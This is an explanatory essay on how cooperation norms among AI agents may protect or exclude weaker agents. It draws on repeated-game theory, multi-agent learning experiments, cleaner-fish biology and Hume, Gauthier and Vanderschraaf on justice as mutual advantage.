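# Cooperation norms and the protection of weaker agents in multi-agent AI systems

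## What are cooperation norms, and in what ways can an agent be weaker?

A cooperation norm is a rule that members of a group follow, despite some disadvantage to themselves, because they expect the others to follow it and to penalise breaches. Queuing is an everyday example. Groups of AI agents (programs that act for a person or firm) can acquire such norms when a designer builds them in or when the agents learn them by dealing with each other. The agents in a group are seldom equals, and a norm may protect all of them or only those able to retaliate. Research on this difference draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on experiments with programs that learn.

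### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists describe what an agent wants with payoffs, which are numbers that are higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

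If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone does. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. An agent that switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0.

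The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that, for the argument to hold, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. Those payoffs may differ from the other player's as long as each ranks the four outcomes in the same order. Very unequal agents can therefore face the same dilemma.

### Repetition and the security level

In a repeated game, the same two agents meet many times, so present conduct can bring reward or punishment later. How much those later payoffs matter to an agent depends on its discount factor δ, the weight it puts on the next round's payoff relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and the same payoff a round later is worth 2.43. The discount factor can also represent the probability that another round takes place.

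Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which sums to 30. An agent that defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 14. At δ = 0.2 the totals are 3.75 and 5.25, so defecting is worth more. The break-even point is δ = 0.5. This kind of cooperation also requires that the agents don't know which round is the last. If both know, they will defect in that round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

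An agent's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Here it is 1, because an agent that always defects never gets less. Manea's lecture notes *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (2016) show that every equilibrium of a repeated game pays each player at least its security level, because a player offered less would instead play its best reply in each round. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a near-converse in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986). If the players are patient enough, any feasible division of payoffs that gives each player more than its security level can arise in equilibrium. With more than two players, this also requires a mild technical condition.

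Repetition can sustain cooperation without making the split even. Suppose A defects in every second round while B always cooperates. A then averages 4 a round and B averages 1.5. If a breach of this arrangement by either agent leads to permanent mutual defection, neither gains by breaking it at δ = 0.9, since mutual defection would leave B with only 1 a round.

### How artificial agents come to act

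In game theory, a rational player knows the payoffs and that the other player is rational, and works out a best reply. A learning agent is a program that starts with none of this. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward.

In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), Smit and Santos simulated 50 simple learning agents that take turns as donor and recipient. In their standard case, the donor can give up 1 point so that the recipient gains 5. Each agent keeps a small table with one entry per action for each situation it can meet (a partner of good or bad reputation, from its own group or the other), and it mostly takes the action with the higher entry. After donating, it moves that entry a tenth of the way toward −1. After receiving a gift, it moves the entry for its last action as a donor a tenth of the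 way toward 5, regardless of why the gift was given. If the group's reputation rule steers gifts toward past donors, the entry for donating tends to rise. Otherwise, the update can reinforce an action that had nothing to do with the gift. Several reputation rules that were stable in theory failed to produce the same cooperation or fairness among these learners, even when the researchers doubled the benefit of a gift.

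In multi-agent reinforcement learning, many agents learn at once, often using neural networks to maximize a discounted sum of future rewards. Usually, each learner treats the others as part of its environment. But the others are learning too, so the environment keeps changing, and such learners often end in mutual defection. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Agents that trained only against another learner came to defect. Agents that played half their games against randomly drawn fixed strategies, and had to infer from the moves alone whom they faced, came to cooperate. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so the result could not have been predicted from a list of equilibria.

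A language-model agent is a large language model that takes actions in an environment as well as producing text. In a typical experiment, the researcher describes the game in words, the model replies with a move, and the record of past moves goes into the next prompt. In reinforcement learning the designer sets the reward, but it is less clear what counts as a payoff for a language model. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) distinguishes stakes that the prompt supplies ("maximise your points") from stakes that come from training, such as a tendency to agree with a majority. A deployed language model that has to "get a good deal" while staying helpful to the supplier's agent has no score for either goal.

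Whether such models behave like rational players depends on the test. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six recent models defected throughout single-round social dilemmas, as theory predicts. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000. This changes only the units, so a rational player would not react. Yet over 10,000 games, the cooperation of five commercial models shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When no number in the prompt exceeded 1, all five cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told to be cooperative. Although the prompts may explain some of this, since the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told the model to maximise a reward, the behaviour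 is still hard to interpret as payoff maximisation.

Language models also differ a great deal from one another, so a result for one is weak evidence about another. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), five open-weight models each played 100 rounds with a fixed partner. Qwen cooperated in every round and scored 300 points, while Phi scored 177. Human players in an earlier experiment averaged 212.

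### Norms, inclusive and selective

The philosopher Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* that expectations settle which of these many equilibria a group plays, because people prefer to follow a social norm if they expect enough others to follow it. Such a norm turns a dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each agent does best by matching what the other is going to do. With the numbers above and δ = 0.9, an agent whose partner will cooperate until the agent defects gets 30 by cooperating and 14 by defecting. If the partner will defect regardless, the agent gets 10 by defecting from the start and 9 by trying cooperation once.

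Bicchieri rejects purely behavioural definitions, because shared habits such as brushing one's teeth would then count as norms. Anagnou and Salge still want a behavioural definition, since nobody knows whether a language model has anything like human expectations. They try to exclude shared habits with three tests. Behaviour in the group must converge, the pattern must depend on the agents' present or past ability to reward or punish one another, and repeated runs under similar conditions must be able to settle on different patterns. The race among trading firms for faster connections fails the last test, because it always ends at the highest speed the technology allows. Pricing algorithms pass all three. In a 2020 simulation that Anagnou and Salge discuss, learning programs kept prices above the competitive level and punished undercutting with temporary price wars, and the price level they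 settled on varied over 1,000 identical runs. The sellers had a cooperation norm, and the buyers, who had no part in enforcing it, paid higher prices as a result.

Sources disagree about whether a norm needs enforcement. Bicchieri allows that some social norms go unenforced and that people often comply without thinking. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, an introductory course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats enforcement as essential. The course seems closer to right about artificial agents, at least those that keep adjusting to reward, because they will tend to abandon a restraint that reduces their reward overall. Language models complicate this because they may carry over a human habit, such as conformity, into a setting where no other agent can reward or punish it.

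The course describes sanctioning as crowd-sourced punishment, in which the agent that imposes the penalty need not be the one that suffered the breach. This matters for anyone who cannot punish, as tipping shows. Diners tend to tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a common explanation, that they expect to return to the local one. A custom of tipping only waiters who will remember is a selective norm, because it requires restraint only toward those who can punish a breach. The norm is inclusive if the custom is to tip everywhere and friends at the table think less of a diner who leaves without tipping, since the waiter at a motorway stop then gets a tip too, despite having no way to retaliate. The drawback of the inclusive norm is that it relies on the friends, whereas the waiter and the diner can sustain a selective norm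 by themselves.

### Five kinds of weakness

An agent may be weaker because it has little power to harm others. In the prisoner's dilemma above, B can respond to A's defection by defecting too, which cuts A's payoff from 3 to 1. If B's defection cut A's payoff only to 2.9, B would have the same moves but almost no deterrent.

Having little to contribute is different from having little power to punish. The two are easy to confuse because in the prisoner's dilemma an agent can punish only by withholding cooperation, so its threat is exactly as large as its contribution. Outside that game, a saboteur with nothing to offer can do great damage, and an agent can contribute a lot without threatening anyone if others can simply take its useful work.

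An agent that is worse at predicting others is weaker, even when both agents have the same payoffs and moves. Weis and colleagues took an agent that had learned to adapt quickly to its partners, froze its learning, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit that adaptability and took the larger share of the reward, a pattern that game theorists call extortion.

The remaining two kinds of weakness concern leaving. An outside option is what an agent gets if no agreement is reached. If the prisoner's dilemma had a third move, "walk away", that gave B 2 whatever A did, B's security level would rise from 1 to 2, and the arrangement that gave it 1.5 a round would no longer be an equilibrium. If walking away gave B only 1.2, B would have a poor outside option, and 1.5 would still be better. An agent with no exit lacks the third move, so its security level stays at 1 even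 if better terms exist elsewhere. A firm's purchasing agent that is allowed to deal with only one platform is in this position, however many rival platforms there are.

An agent can also be worse off than another without having less leverage. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and serves five extra years in every outcome. The extra years don't change either prisoner's incentives, and neither gains leverage over the other.

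Experiments usually vary at most one of these things and hold the rest fixed. Demir and colleagues note that research on social dilemmas among learning agents rarely addresses asymmetry; their own work gives agents different rewards. Weis and colleagues study agents that differ in what they have learned about each other. So a result or remedy for one kind of weakness may not carry over to another. For example, a better outside option helps an agent that knows it is getting a bad deal much more than it helps one that keeps expecting the deal to improve because it predicts others poorly.

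### Three fates of a weaker agent

The group may include the weaker agent on fair terms, as when both sides cooperate and get 3 each. It may include the agent on poor terms, as in the arrangement that gives 4 to one side and 1.5 to the other. Or it may exclude the agent, so that the others keep the norm among themselves and the weaker agent gets only what it can secure alone.

Exclusion is easy to miss because a population can shut some agents out and still have a high overall rate of cooperation. Smit and Santos examined every combination of reputation rule and group strategies in their model, with a majority of 90% and a minority of 10%. In some stable combinations, the majority cooperated only with its own members and the minority always defected. The overall rate of cooperation was still high, because about 81% of random encounters in such a population are between two majority agents.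 Smit and Santos therefore measured fairness separately, as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. Fairness can also be high when cooperation is low, since the groups are perfectly equal if everyone defects. The two groups differed only in size and label, so the excluded minority had none of the five weaknesses, except that its members had fewer partners from their own group.

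Telling fair terms from poor ones is harder because it requires a benchmark. Demir and colleagues argue that raw payoffs are misleading when agents differ, so they rescale each agent's reward by where it falls between that agent's worst and best outcomes. When both prisoners in their example cooperate, each scores 0.67, although one serves one year and the other six. This works for their purpose of telling cooperators from defectors. But it is a lenient standard of fair treatment, because an agent confined to a low range of outcomes would count as well treated whenever its reward was near the top of that range. A ratio of raw payoffs is too strict, because it gives a lower score to any arrangement in which a less capable agent ends up with less, even if the others treat it exactly as they treat each other.

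## Why might agents restrain themselves only toward those who can harm them?

Whether a weaker agent gets fair terms, poor terms or no protection under a cooperation norm depends a good deal on what the others stand to lose by mistreating it. Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the folk theorem shows that patient players who interact repeatedly can sustain a wide range of outcomes, which can include ones that leave a weak agent with almost nothing.

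### How little a weak agent can end up with

The theorem relies on the security level. For player j, this is the payoff from j's best reply when the others choose the actions that hurt j most:

v_j = min (over the others' actions) of max (over j's actions) of j's payoff

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* shows that patient players can sustain any feasible division that gives each player more than its security level. In the simplest proof, everyone plays their part in the division until one player departs from it, and the others hold that player to its security level from then on. A patient player gains little from one departure compared with what it loses in all the later rounds.

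Suppose a weak agent would get 3 a round if the others respected it but can secure only 0.2 by itself. An arrangement that gives it 0.3 forever is an equilibrium, just as one that gives it 3 is. The folk theorem doesn't determine which one the group will choose. But the less an agent can secure by itself, the more bad arrangements there are that it can't improve on by acting alone.

### When respect pays

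A strong agent, A, interacts with a weak agent, B, over repeated rounds. In each round, A gets a payoff of 3 if it respects B and 5 if it takes from B. Once A takes from B, B can reduce A's payoff by h in every later round, perhaps by withholding help or by sabotage.

If A always respects B, it gets 3 a round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If A takes once, it may as well keep taking, since B is already doing its worst. A then gets 5 now and 5 − h in every later round, worth 5 + δ(5 − h)/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ leaves 3 on one side and 5 − δh on the other, so respect pays only if

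δh ≥ 2.

A gains 2 each time it takes from B, then faces a penalty h in the next round, which discounting reduces to δh. When δ = 0.9, always respecting B is worth 30 to A. If h = 1, then δh is 0.9 and always taking is worth 41, so A takes. If h = 4, then δh is 3.6 and always taking is worth 14, so A respects B. A breaks even when h is about 2.2.

This condition does not include B's loss, so A has the same incentive to take from B whether B loses 2 or 200, unless A's designer has built B's losses into A's reward. In that case, the figure of 5 should already have accounted for them.

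If h = 1, more patience won't help B, because δ is below 1 and δh can never reach 2. The folk theorem gives the same result. A can guarantee itself a payoff of 5 − h by taking in every round, and this is its security level. When h = 1, that level is 4, but respecting B gives A only 3, and no equilibrium gives a player less than its security level. When h = 4, A's security level drops to 1, and respect becomes possible at any δ of at least 0.5. B is therefore unprotected at least as much because A's security level is high as because B's own is low. The power to harm A isn't sufficient either. If A and a partner with h = 4 are unlikely to meet again, so that δ is 0.4, then δh is 1.6 and A takes from that partner too.

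### A second strong agent

Suppose a second strong agent, C, joins the group. In every round, A and C each deal with B and with each other. In each dealing, a strong agent earns 3 by respecting its partner and 5 by taking from it. B can still reduce a taker's payoff by only 1 in every later round, but A and C can each impose a penalty of 4. Suppose for now that imposing a penalty doesn't reduce the punisher's own payoff.

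Under an inclusive norm, everyone penalises any agent that takes from another, whoever the victim is. Under a selective norm, the strong agents penalise only those who take from the strong, and B retaliates alone when someone takes from it. The table gives the total value to A of four plans at δ = 0.9, assuming the other agents follow the norm in force.

| A's plan | Inclusive norm | Selective norm |
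|---|---|---|
| Respect both | 60 | 60 |
| Take from B only | 35 | 71 |
| Take from C only | 35 | 44 |
| Take from both | 55 | 55 |

Under the inclusive norm, A does best by respecting both B and C. Under the selective norm, A does best by respecting C and taking from B. The same is true for C with A and C swapped, so both norms are equilibria. The strong agents get 60 each under the inclusive norm and 71 each under the selective one. They would get 80 each if B stopped retaliating, which it might do because retaliation doesn't stop them from taking.

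The strong agents therefore have a common interest in the selective norm, but the group may not end up there. If C expects to penalise every taking and A knows it, A gets 35 by taking from B alone, and A can't bring about the selective norm by itself. A and C would have to change their expectations together, which may be easy for agents that can talk to each other.

The inclusive norm is also the more fragile of the two, because C's threat has to deter A from taking from both partners at once. B's retaliation could not deter A on its own, but without its penalty of 1, taking from both would be worth 64 to A, and A would break the norm.

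### What would make the bystander's punishment worth its cost?

Penalising another agent usually lowers the punisher's own payoff. Suppose C loses 1 in each round that it penalises A. If A takes from B, the inclusive norm requires C, which lost nothing from the taking, to penalise A in every later round, for a total loss worth 9. If C faces no consequence for failing to penalise A, it won't do so, and A will take from B because it expects this. A victim has more reason to punish than a bystander like C, because it may win better treatment for itself.

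The short proof of the folk theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the others will carry out the punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin then look for equilibria in which punishing is in the punisher's interest at every stage. Keeping punishments short helps. In the example, one round of penalty after each taking deters A exactly as well as a permanent one, because A still weighs a gain against a single discounted penalty. C's loss from punishing a single taking falls from 9 to 0.9.

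C still needs a reason to accept even that loss. One answer in the literature is to threaten anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to carry out that threat, and so on without end. If C shirks in a group of three, only B and the taker are left to penalise it, but B's penalty might be enough. Shirking raises C's payoff by 1, while two rounds of B's penalty would lower it by 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. So a weak agent that cannot deter a taker may still be able to deter a third party from neglecting a duty that takes little to perform.

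Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for three or more players is to reward the punishers. This works only if the group can raise a punisher's payoff without a matching rise in the offender's, which is roughly what the theorem's technical condition guarantees. Manea points out that punishers cannot be given an incentive if their payoffs are identical to the offender's. If two strong agents, A and C, worked for the same firm and shared one reward, each would lose whatever the other lost, so neither would have an incentive to punish the other for harming B, the weaker agent.

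A bystander might also benefit from a good reputation. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), 64.8% of language-model agents punished another agent's selfishness when their decision was public, and 48.9% did when it was private. Agents that later had to decide whom to trust with money sent more to punishers. The researchers had first checked the agents' design against a human experiment, so the models may be reproducing a human pattern. Reputation also doesn't explain all of the punishment, since nearly half of the agents punished in private. The result is still relevant to C, but a reputation for defending the weak is valuable only if somebody rewards it, and strong agents seem unlikely to do so under a selective norm.

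There is some evidence that artificial agents can at least follow rules of this kind. The agents in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) reliably carried out assigned strategies that penalised non-punishers as well as defectors, and defection declined once the researchers gave punishment explicit values. But it is much easier for an agent to follow an assigned rule than to find a reason to make sacrifices to protect a stranger.

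### How learning agents could arrive at a selective norm

An agent can become selective without doing this algebra. A learning agent could keep separate estimates, for each kind of partner, of the value of respecting and of taking. When it takes from a strong partner, it gets 5 and then 1 in each later round, so its estimate for taking settles near 14, against 30 for respect. When it takes from a weak partner, it gets 5 and then 4 in each later round, so the estimate settles near 41. The agent learns to restrain itself only toward strong partners, although nobody gave it a rule about strength.

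To learn restraint only toward those who can harm it, an agent must try taking from others at some point, and its training must link later penalties to the earlier act that provoked them. The agent must also be able to tell strong partners from weak ones.

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) reports evidence for the first part of this explanation. Researchers paired new learners with fixed "teachers" in a coin-collecting game. Learners whose teacher always cooperated learned to exploit it. Learners whose teacher responded to selfishness with selfishness learned to cooperate, and both sides did better in the long run. But each learner met only one kind of teacher, so none had to treat two kinds of partner differently.

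Agents can tell partners apart without labels, as those trained by Weis and colleagues did from moves alone. Such a learner could presumably detect that a partner's retaliation does little harm, though the agents in that experiment were all equally able to harm each other.

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) come closest to a direct test in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*. In one part of the study, 32 learning agents each chose a partner every round and played a prisoner's dilemma with it. Depending on the setting, agents saw each candidate's last one, five or ten moves, and in half the settings they also saw the candidate's identity. The researchers ran each setting 20 times for 200,000 rounds.

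When agents could see one past move and no identities, mutual cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds. When they could see five or ten moves, it took about 100,000 rounds to reach its peak. Son and colleagues attribute the delay to exploiters, who could use the longer record to pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid retaliators. An agent that retaliates has some defections in its record, whereas one that always cooperates has almost none. Exploitation declined only after its victims had learned to retaliate. By the end of the runs, the length of the record made no significant difference to the level of cooperation.

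Mutual cooperation fell further, to less than 30% of interactions, when agents could see who a partner was but only its last move. Son and colleagues argue that this happens because an exploiter only has to learn to defect against one chosen victim, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against several exploiters separately. Mutual cooperation rose above 50% again when agents could also see five or ten past moves, because they then relied less on identity.

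This is good evidence that learners single out partners who won't retaliate, but weaker evidence about partners who can't. All 32 agents had the same payoffs, so any victim could start retaliating, and exploitation ended because victims did. An agent with h = 1 can adopt the same retaliating strategy, but A will still take from it. The experiment may therefore understate how long exploitation would last among unequal agents.

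No published experiment seems to test the selective norm directly, by training learners among partners with unequal power to harm and then checking whom they spare. The worked example gives some idea of what such an experiment might find. Suppose a learner can't distinguish strong partners (h = 4) from weak ones (h = 1), so it must either respect them all or take from them all. If a share s of its partners is strong, taking is worth 14s + 41(1 − s) per partner on average, and respect is worth 30. Respect is the better policy once s exceeds about 0.41, so if half the population is strong, the learner would do better to respect everyone, including the weak partners it would take from if it could identify them.

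That protection can fail once the learner starts testing its partners. Suppose strong victims penalise a taking for one round and then forgive it, and the learner can remember individual partners. It can take once from each new partner to see how that partner responds. If the partner is strong, the learner loses 1.6. If the partner is weak, the learner can go on taking and gains 11. Respecting everyone is then the better policy only if at least about 87% of partners are strong. Short, forgiving punishments therefore reduce not only what a bystander loses by doing its duty, but also what the learner loses by finding out who is weak. Eriksson (2022) makes a related argument in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* that self-interested agents lose their reason to share with people who can never contribute to a common product once they can identify those people.

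### Cleaner fish and their clients

Biologists have found this selective restraint on coral reefs. The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* is a small fish that eats parasites off other fish, called clients. It prefers to eat the mucus that protects a client's skin, but eating mucus harms the client, and biologists call it cheating. Clients visibly jolt when this happens, so observers can count the bites. About 15% of client species hunt fish of the cleaner's size, and the rest are harmless grazers or plankton feeders. Bshary and Noë (2003), in *Biological Markets*, report that predatory clients had a median of 0 jolts per 100 seconds of cleaning, while the average across all clients was about 5. The comparison comes from field observations Bshary published in 2001.

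Predators got this treatment whether or not they could go to another cleaner, so their power to harm seems to matter more than their ability to leave. An experiment from Bshary and Grutter's 2002 paper on asymmetric cheating opportunities, which Bshary and Noë also describe, removed the client's ability to respond. The researchers gave cleaners an anaesthetised surgeonfish without parasites and put prawns in the tank as an alternative. Most cleaners scraped the surgeonfish anyway.

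Harmless clients can have effective defences against cleaners that bite them. Clients that live near a single cleaning station often chase a cleaner that bites them, and the median number of jolts, a sign of being bitten, is 0 on their next visit. Clients that range more widely leave and try another station. When Bshary compared species of similar size, he found no significant difference in jolts between the two groups. Some clients have neither defence. Fish that visited in large schools jolted about 20 times per 100 seconds, compared with about 5 when members of the same species came alone, perhaps because a bitten fish stays until its school leaves.

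Fish that swim poorly fare worst with cleaner fish. In *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics*, Bshary and Noë describe a slow species of pufferfish that jolted in every interaction with an adult cleaner, at almost every touch. This agrees with a model by Johnstone and Bshary (2002), in *From parasitism to mutualism*, in which cooperation can survive even if only one side can cheat, provided the potential victim has enough control over how long the interaction lasts.

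Cleaner fish can quickly learn restraint when their partners chase them or leave. In *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter (2005) offered 24 cleaners a plastic plate with fish flakes and prawn, which they preferred. When cleaners in one group of eight ate prawn, the plate "chased" them. In another group the plate withdrew, and in a control group it did nothing. After six training sessions, the chased and withdrawal groups ate significantly less prawn than before, even though the plate didn't respond in the final test. The control group went from eating 92% prawn to 100%.

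The other terms in the condition δh ≥ 2 also have rough counterparts, with the 2 corresponding to the temptation. *Power and temptation cause shifts between exploitation and cooperation* (2013) found that the threat of the client leaving made cleaners eat against their preference only when that preference was weak. Triki, Li Richter and colleagues found in *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* that well-fed cleaners behaved more cooperatively toward plates of food, but not when the temptation was high.

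The best comparison for δ is with a related cleaner fish, *Labroides bicolor*, which roams the reef and often won't meet the same client again. According to *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, it cheats more than *L. dimidiatus*. It also cheats less in the core of its range than elsewhere, because it is more likely to meet a client again soon there.

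Cleaner fish also show more restraint with other cleaners that pose a greater threat. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* (Raihani, Grutter and Bshary, 2012) reports experiments in which females fed against their preference more when beside an unfamiliar male than when beside their own partner. Males are larger than females and more aggressive toward females they don't know.

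The parallel is weakest for predators, where the contrast between clients is sharpest. A cleaner can't learn from being eaten, and in hundreds of observations Bshary never saw a predator try to eat a cleaner during cleaning. Restraint toward predators may therefore have evolved rather than been learned, and the experiments that demonstrate learning involve only chasing and leaving. The ability to learn isn't always enough either, since in the 2013 experiment a species that doesn't clean failed to adjust its feeding under the same conditions.

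Predatory and harmless clients are also different species, and they may differ in more than the threat they pose to cleaners. Bshary and Noë's later review cites a study in which body size, parasite load and mucus quality explained as much of the variation in jolts as manoeuvrability and the choice of other cleaners did. The pattern also doesn't extend to all cleaners. Caribbean cleaning gobies prefer parasites to mucus, so their clients have little to guard against.

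More important for the question of norms, no client punishes a cleaner on another client's behalf, so the reef shows selective restraint between pairs of fish but nothing that corresponds to C's decision about whether to defend B. Bystanders do react to how a cleaner treats others, but for their own reasons. Waiting clients invited a cleaner to inspect them at a median rate of 100% when they had apparently seen its previous interaction go well, and 15% when it had gone badly. Bshary and Noë also cautiously report unpublished data in which cleaners cheated less in front of bystanders that could go elsewhere.

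This reaction doesn't require bystanders to sacrifice anything for the victim, because avoiding a cheat is in their own interest. It protects even a weak fish while the cleaner is working on it. But it works only if the bystander expects to be treated as the victim was. C knows that A takes only from agents that can't hit back, so C learns nothing about how A will treat it by watching A take from B.

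## Can self-interest protect agents who can never retaliate?

Cleaner fish spare clients that can leave, chase them or eat them, and waiting clients react only to cheating that might also happen to them. Neither mechanism helps a victim that has no defence and whose fate no bystander expects to share. David Hume described such a victim in section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist people or make them "feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought "the laws of humanity" would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them nothing as a matter of justice and the creatures could own no property.

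Hume argued that justice exists only because it is useful. On his account, people respect each other's possessions because each gains when the others do the same, and they would gain nothing by extending this arrangement to creatures that can't disturb anyone's possessions. According to Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, Hume was uncomfortable with this implication. He accused European settlers in the Americas of taking the native peoples for such creatures, and of throwing off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". He never explained what made the settlers' conduct unjust as well as inhumane. If it was unjust because the native peoples could in fact resist, then the injustice lay in misjudging their strength, which doesn't seem to be what was wrong with it.

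David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) derives moral rules from the bargains that self-interested agents would strike. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality" (quoted by Sugden). He expected readers to object, and recommended "trusting theory rather than intuition". Van Schoelandt's *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (2022) cites a summary of Gauthier's position that adds children and future generations to the list. On this view, these groups are excluded because they offer today's able adults no benefit beyond what those adults could get unilaterally.

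Gauthier's test excludes more agents from justice than Hume's does. Hume excludes creatures that can't make anyone suffer for mistreating them. Gauthier's test can exclude even a useful agent, if the strong can take what it produces without its agreement.

### The vulnerability objection

Hume and Gauthier are central to the tradition of justice as mutual advantage, which holds that the rules of justice are those that self-interested agents would each gain by keeping. The vulnerability objection is that this theory leaves the vulnerable unprotected, and so can't be a theory of justice. Many people think that if justice requires anything, it requires that nobody starves because of illness or disability.

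In the narrowest technical sense, "vulnerable" people can contribute nothing to the surplus that cooperation produces. Eriksson prefers a wider definition, in which they contribute less than they need to take out, because hardly anyone contributes nothing. Eriksson also notes that the objection has the same form when contributing means holding back, as when two musicians who share a wall take turns practising. Someone who could never disturb the neighbours has no restraint to offer in return.

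Sugden defends Hume by pointing out that he meant justice to cover only part of morality. In Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, "justice" is the customary name for three sets of rules, which concern stable possession, transfer by consent and the keeping of promises. A father's duty to look after his children belongs to humanity instead, and Hume treated it as no less strict than the duty to repay a debt. The two kinds of duty arise from different feelings. This defence is fair, but it gives up on self-interest as protection for the weak. Hume's creatures would depend on the sympathy of those who live among them, and a self-interested learning agent may have no sympathy.

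### Vanderschraaf's provider-recipient game

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, tries to answer the objection without appealing to sympathy. He argues that critics have assumed a "Contribution Requirement", under which only those who can and do contribute have a claim to any of the surplus, and that justice as mutual advantage doesn't need this requirement.

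A mutually advantageous system of rules has to give people a reason to comply, so those who comply get the benefits and those who break the rules lose them. An agent that can neither comply nor break the rules falls into neither group, so the theory leaves open what it should get. Vanderschraaf offers a game in which such an agent gets an equal share. Eriksson describes the version in Vanderschraaf's later book, *Strategic Justice* (2019).

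The game has no fixed last round. In each round, agents are paired at random, with one as the provider and the other as the recipient. The provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer. An active recipient can accept or reject the offer, and rejecting it destroys the whole good, so the provider has a reason to offer something. An inactive recipient can do nothing and gets whatever the provider offers. Because the roles change at random, a provider in one round may be an inactive recipient in a later one.

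This example helps show why agents might want a rule of equal sharing. Suppose each agent is a provider in half the rounds, an active recipient in a quarter and an inactive recipient in a quarter. The whole good is worth 10 to an agent and half of it is worth 7, because the first half meets more urgent needs. The table gives an agent's average payoff in each role under three rules.

| Role | Share with nobody | Share with active recipients only | Share with everyone |
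|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 10 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Active recipient | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Inactive recipient | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Average over all rounds | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The first column assumes that active recipients accept getting nothing. If they destroyed the good in protest, the average would be even lower. Every agent does best under the third rule, which works like insurance. Each agent gives up some of the good when it has plenty and receives some when it would otherwise have nothing. This insurance helps only because half the good is worth more than half as much as the whole. If half were worth 5, all three averages would be 5 and the agents would have no reason to prefer one rule to another.

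A provider facing an inactive recipient is still tempted to keep everything, since it would get 10 instead of 7 and the recipient can't respond. To counter this, every agent has a standing, either innocent or guilty. Agents start out innocent and become guilty if they offer less than half to an innocent agent. Providers offer half to innocent recipients and nothing to guilty ones. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one.

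With the numbers above, an agent that follows the rule gets 7 in every round. An agent that keeps the whole good once gets 10 in that round and is guilty from then on. It then receives nothing as a recipient, and as a provider it loses the good whenever it meets an active recipient. It keeps the whole good only when it meets an inactive recipient, which happens in a quarter of all rounds, so it averages 2.5 a round. Cheating gains 3 now and loses an average of 4.5 in every later round. Sharing is the better policy at any discount factor δ above 0.4. At δ = 0.9, sharing is worth 70 and cheating 32.5.

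Most of the punishment also benefits whoever carries it out. When a strong agent had to give something up to punish another for harming a weak one, it needed a further reason to do so. Here, a provider that refuses to share with a guilty recipient gets 10 instead of 7. An active recipient that rejects a guilty provider's offer loses what it was offered, but a guilty provider that expects rejection has no reason to offer anything. The inactive recipient is therefore safe despite having no power, as long as the other agents find out how providers treated it. That could be difficult in practice, because the victim may be unable to report the offence.

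### When the others can tell who will never contribute

The agents in the table share with inactive agents because each of them will be inactive in a quarter of the rounds. Eriksson reports a result from Vanderschraaf's model about an unlucky agent that meets only inactive recipients whenever it is the provider, and so loses as much as possible by sharing with everyone. Even this agent does better under universal sharing than under a rule of sharing only with active recipients, provided that it is itself inactive more than 29.29% of the time.

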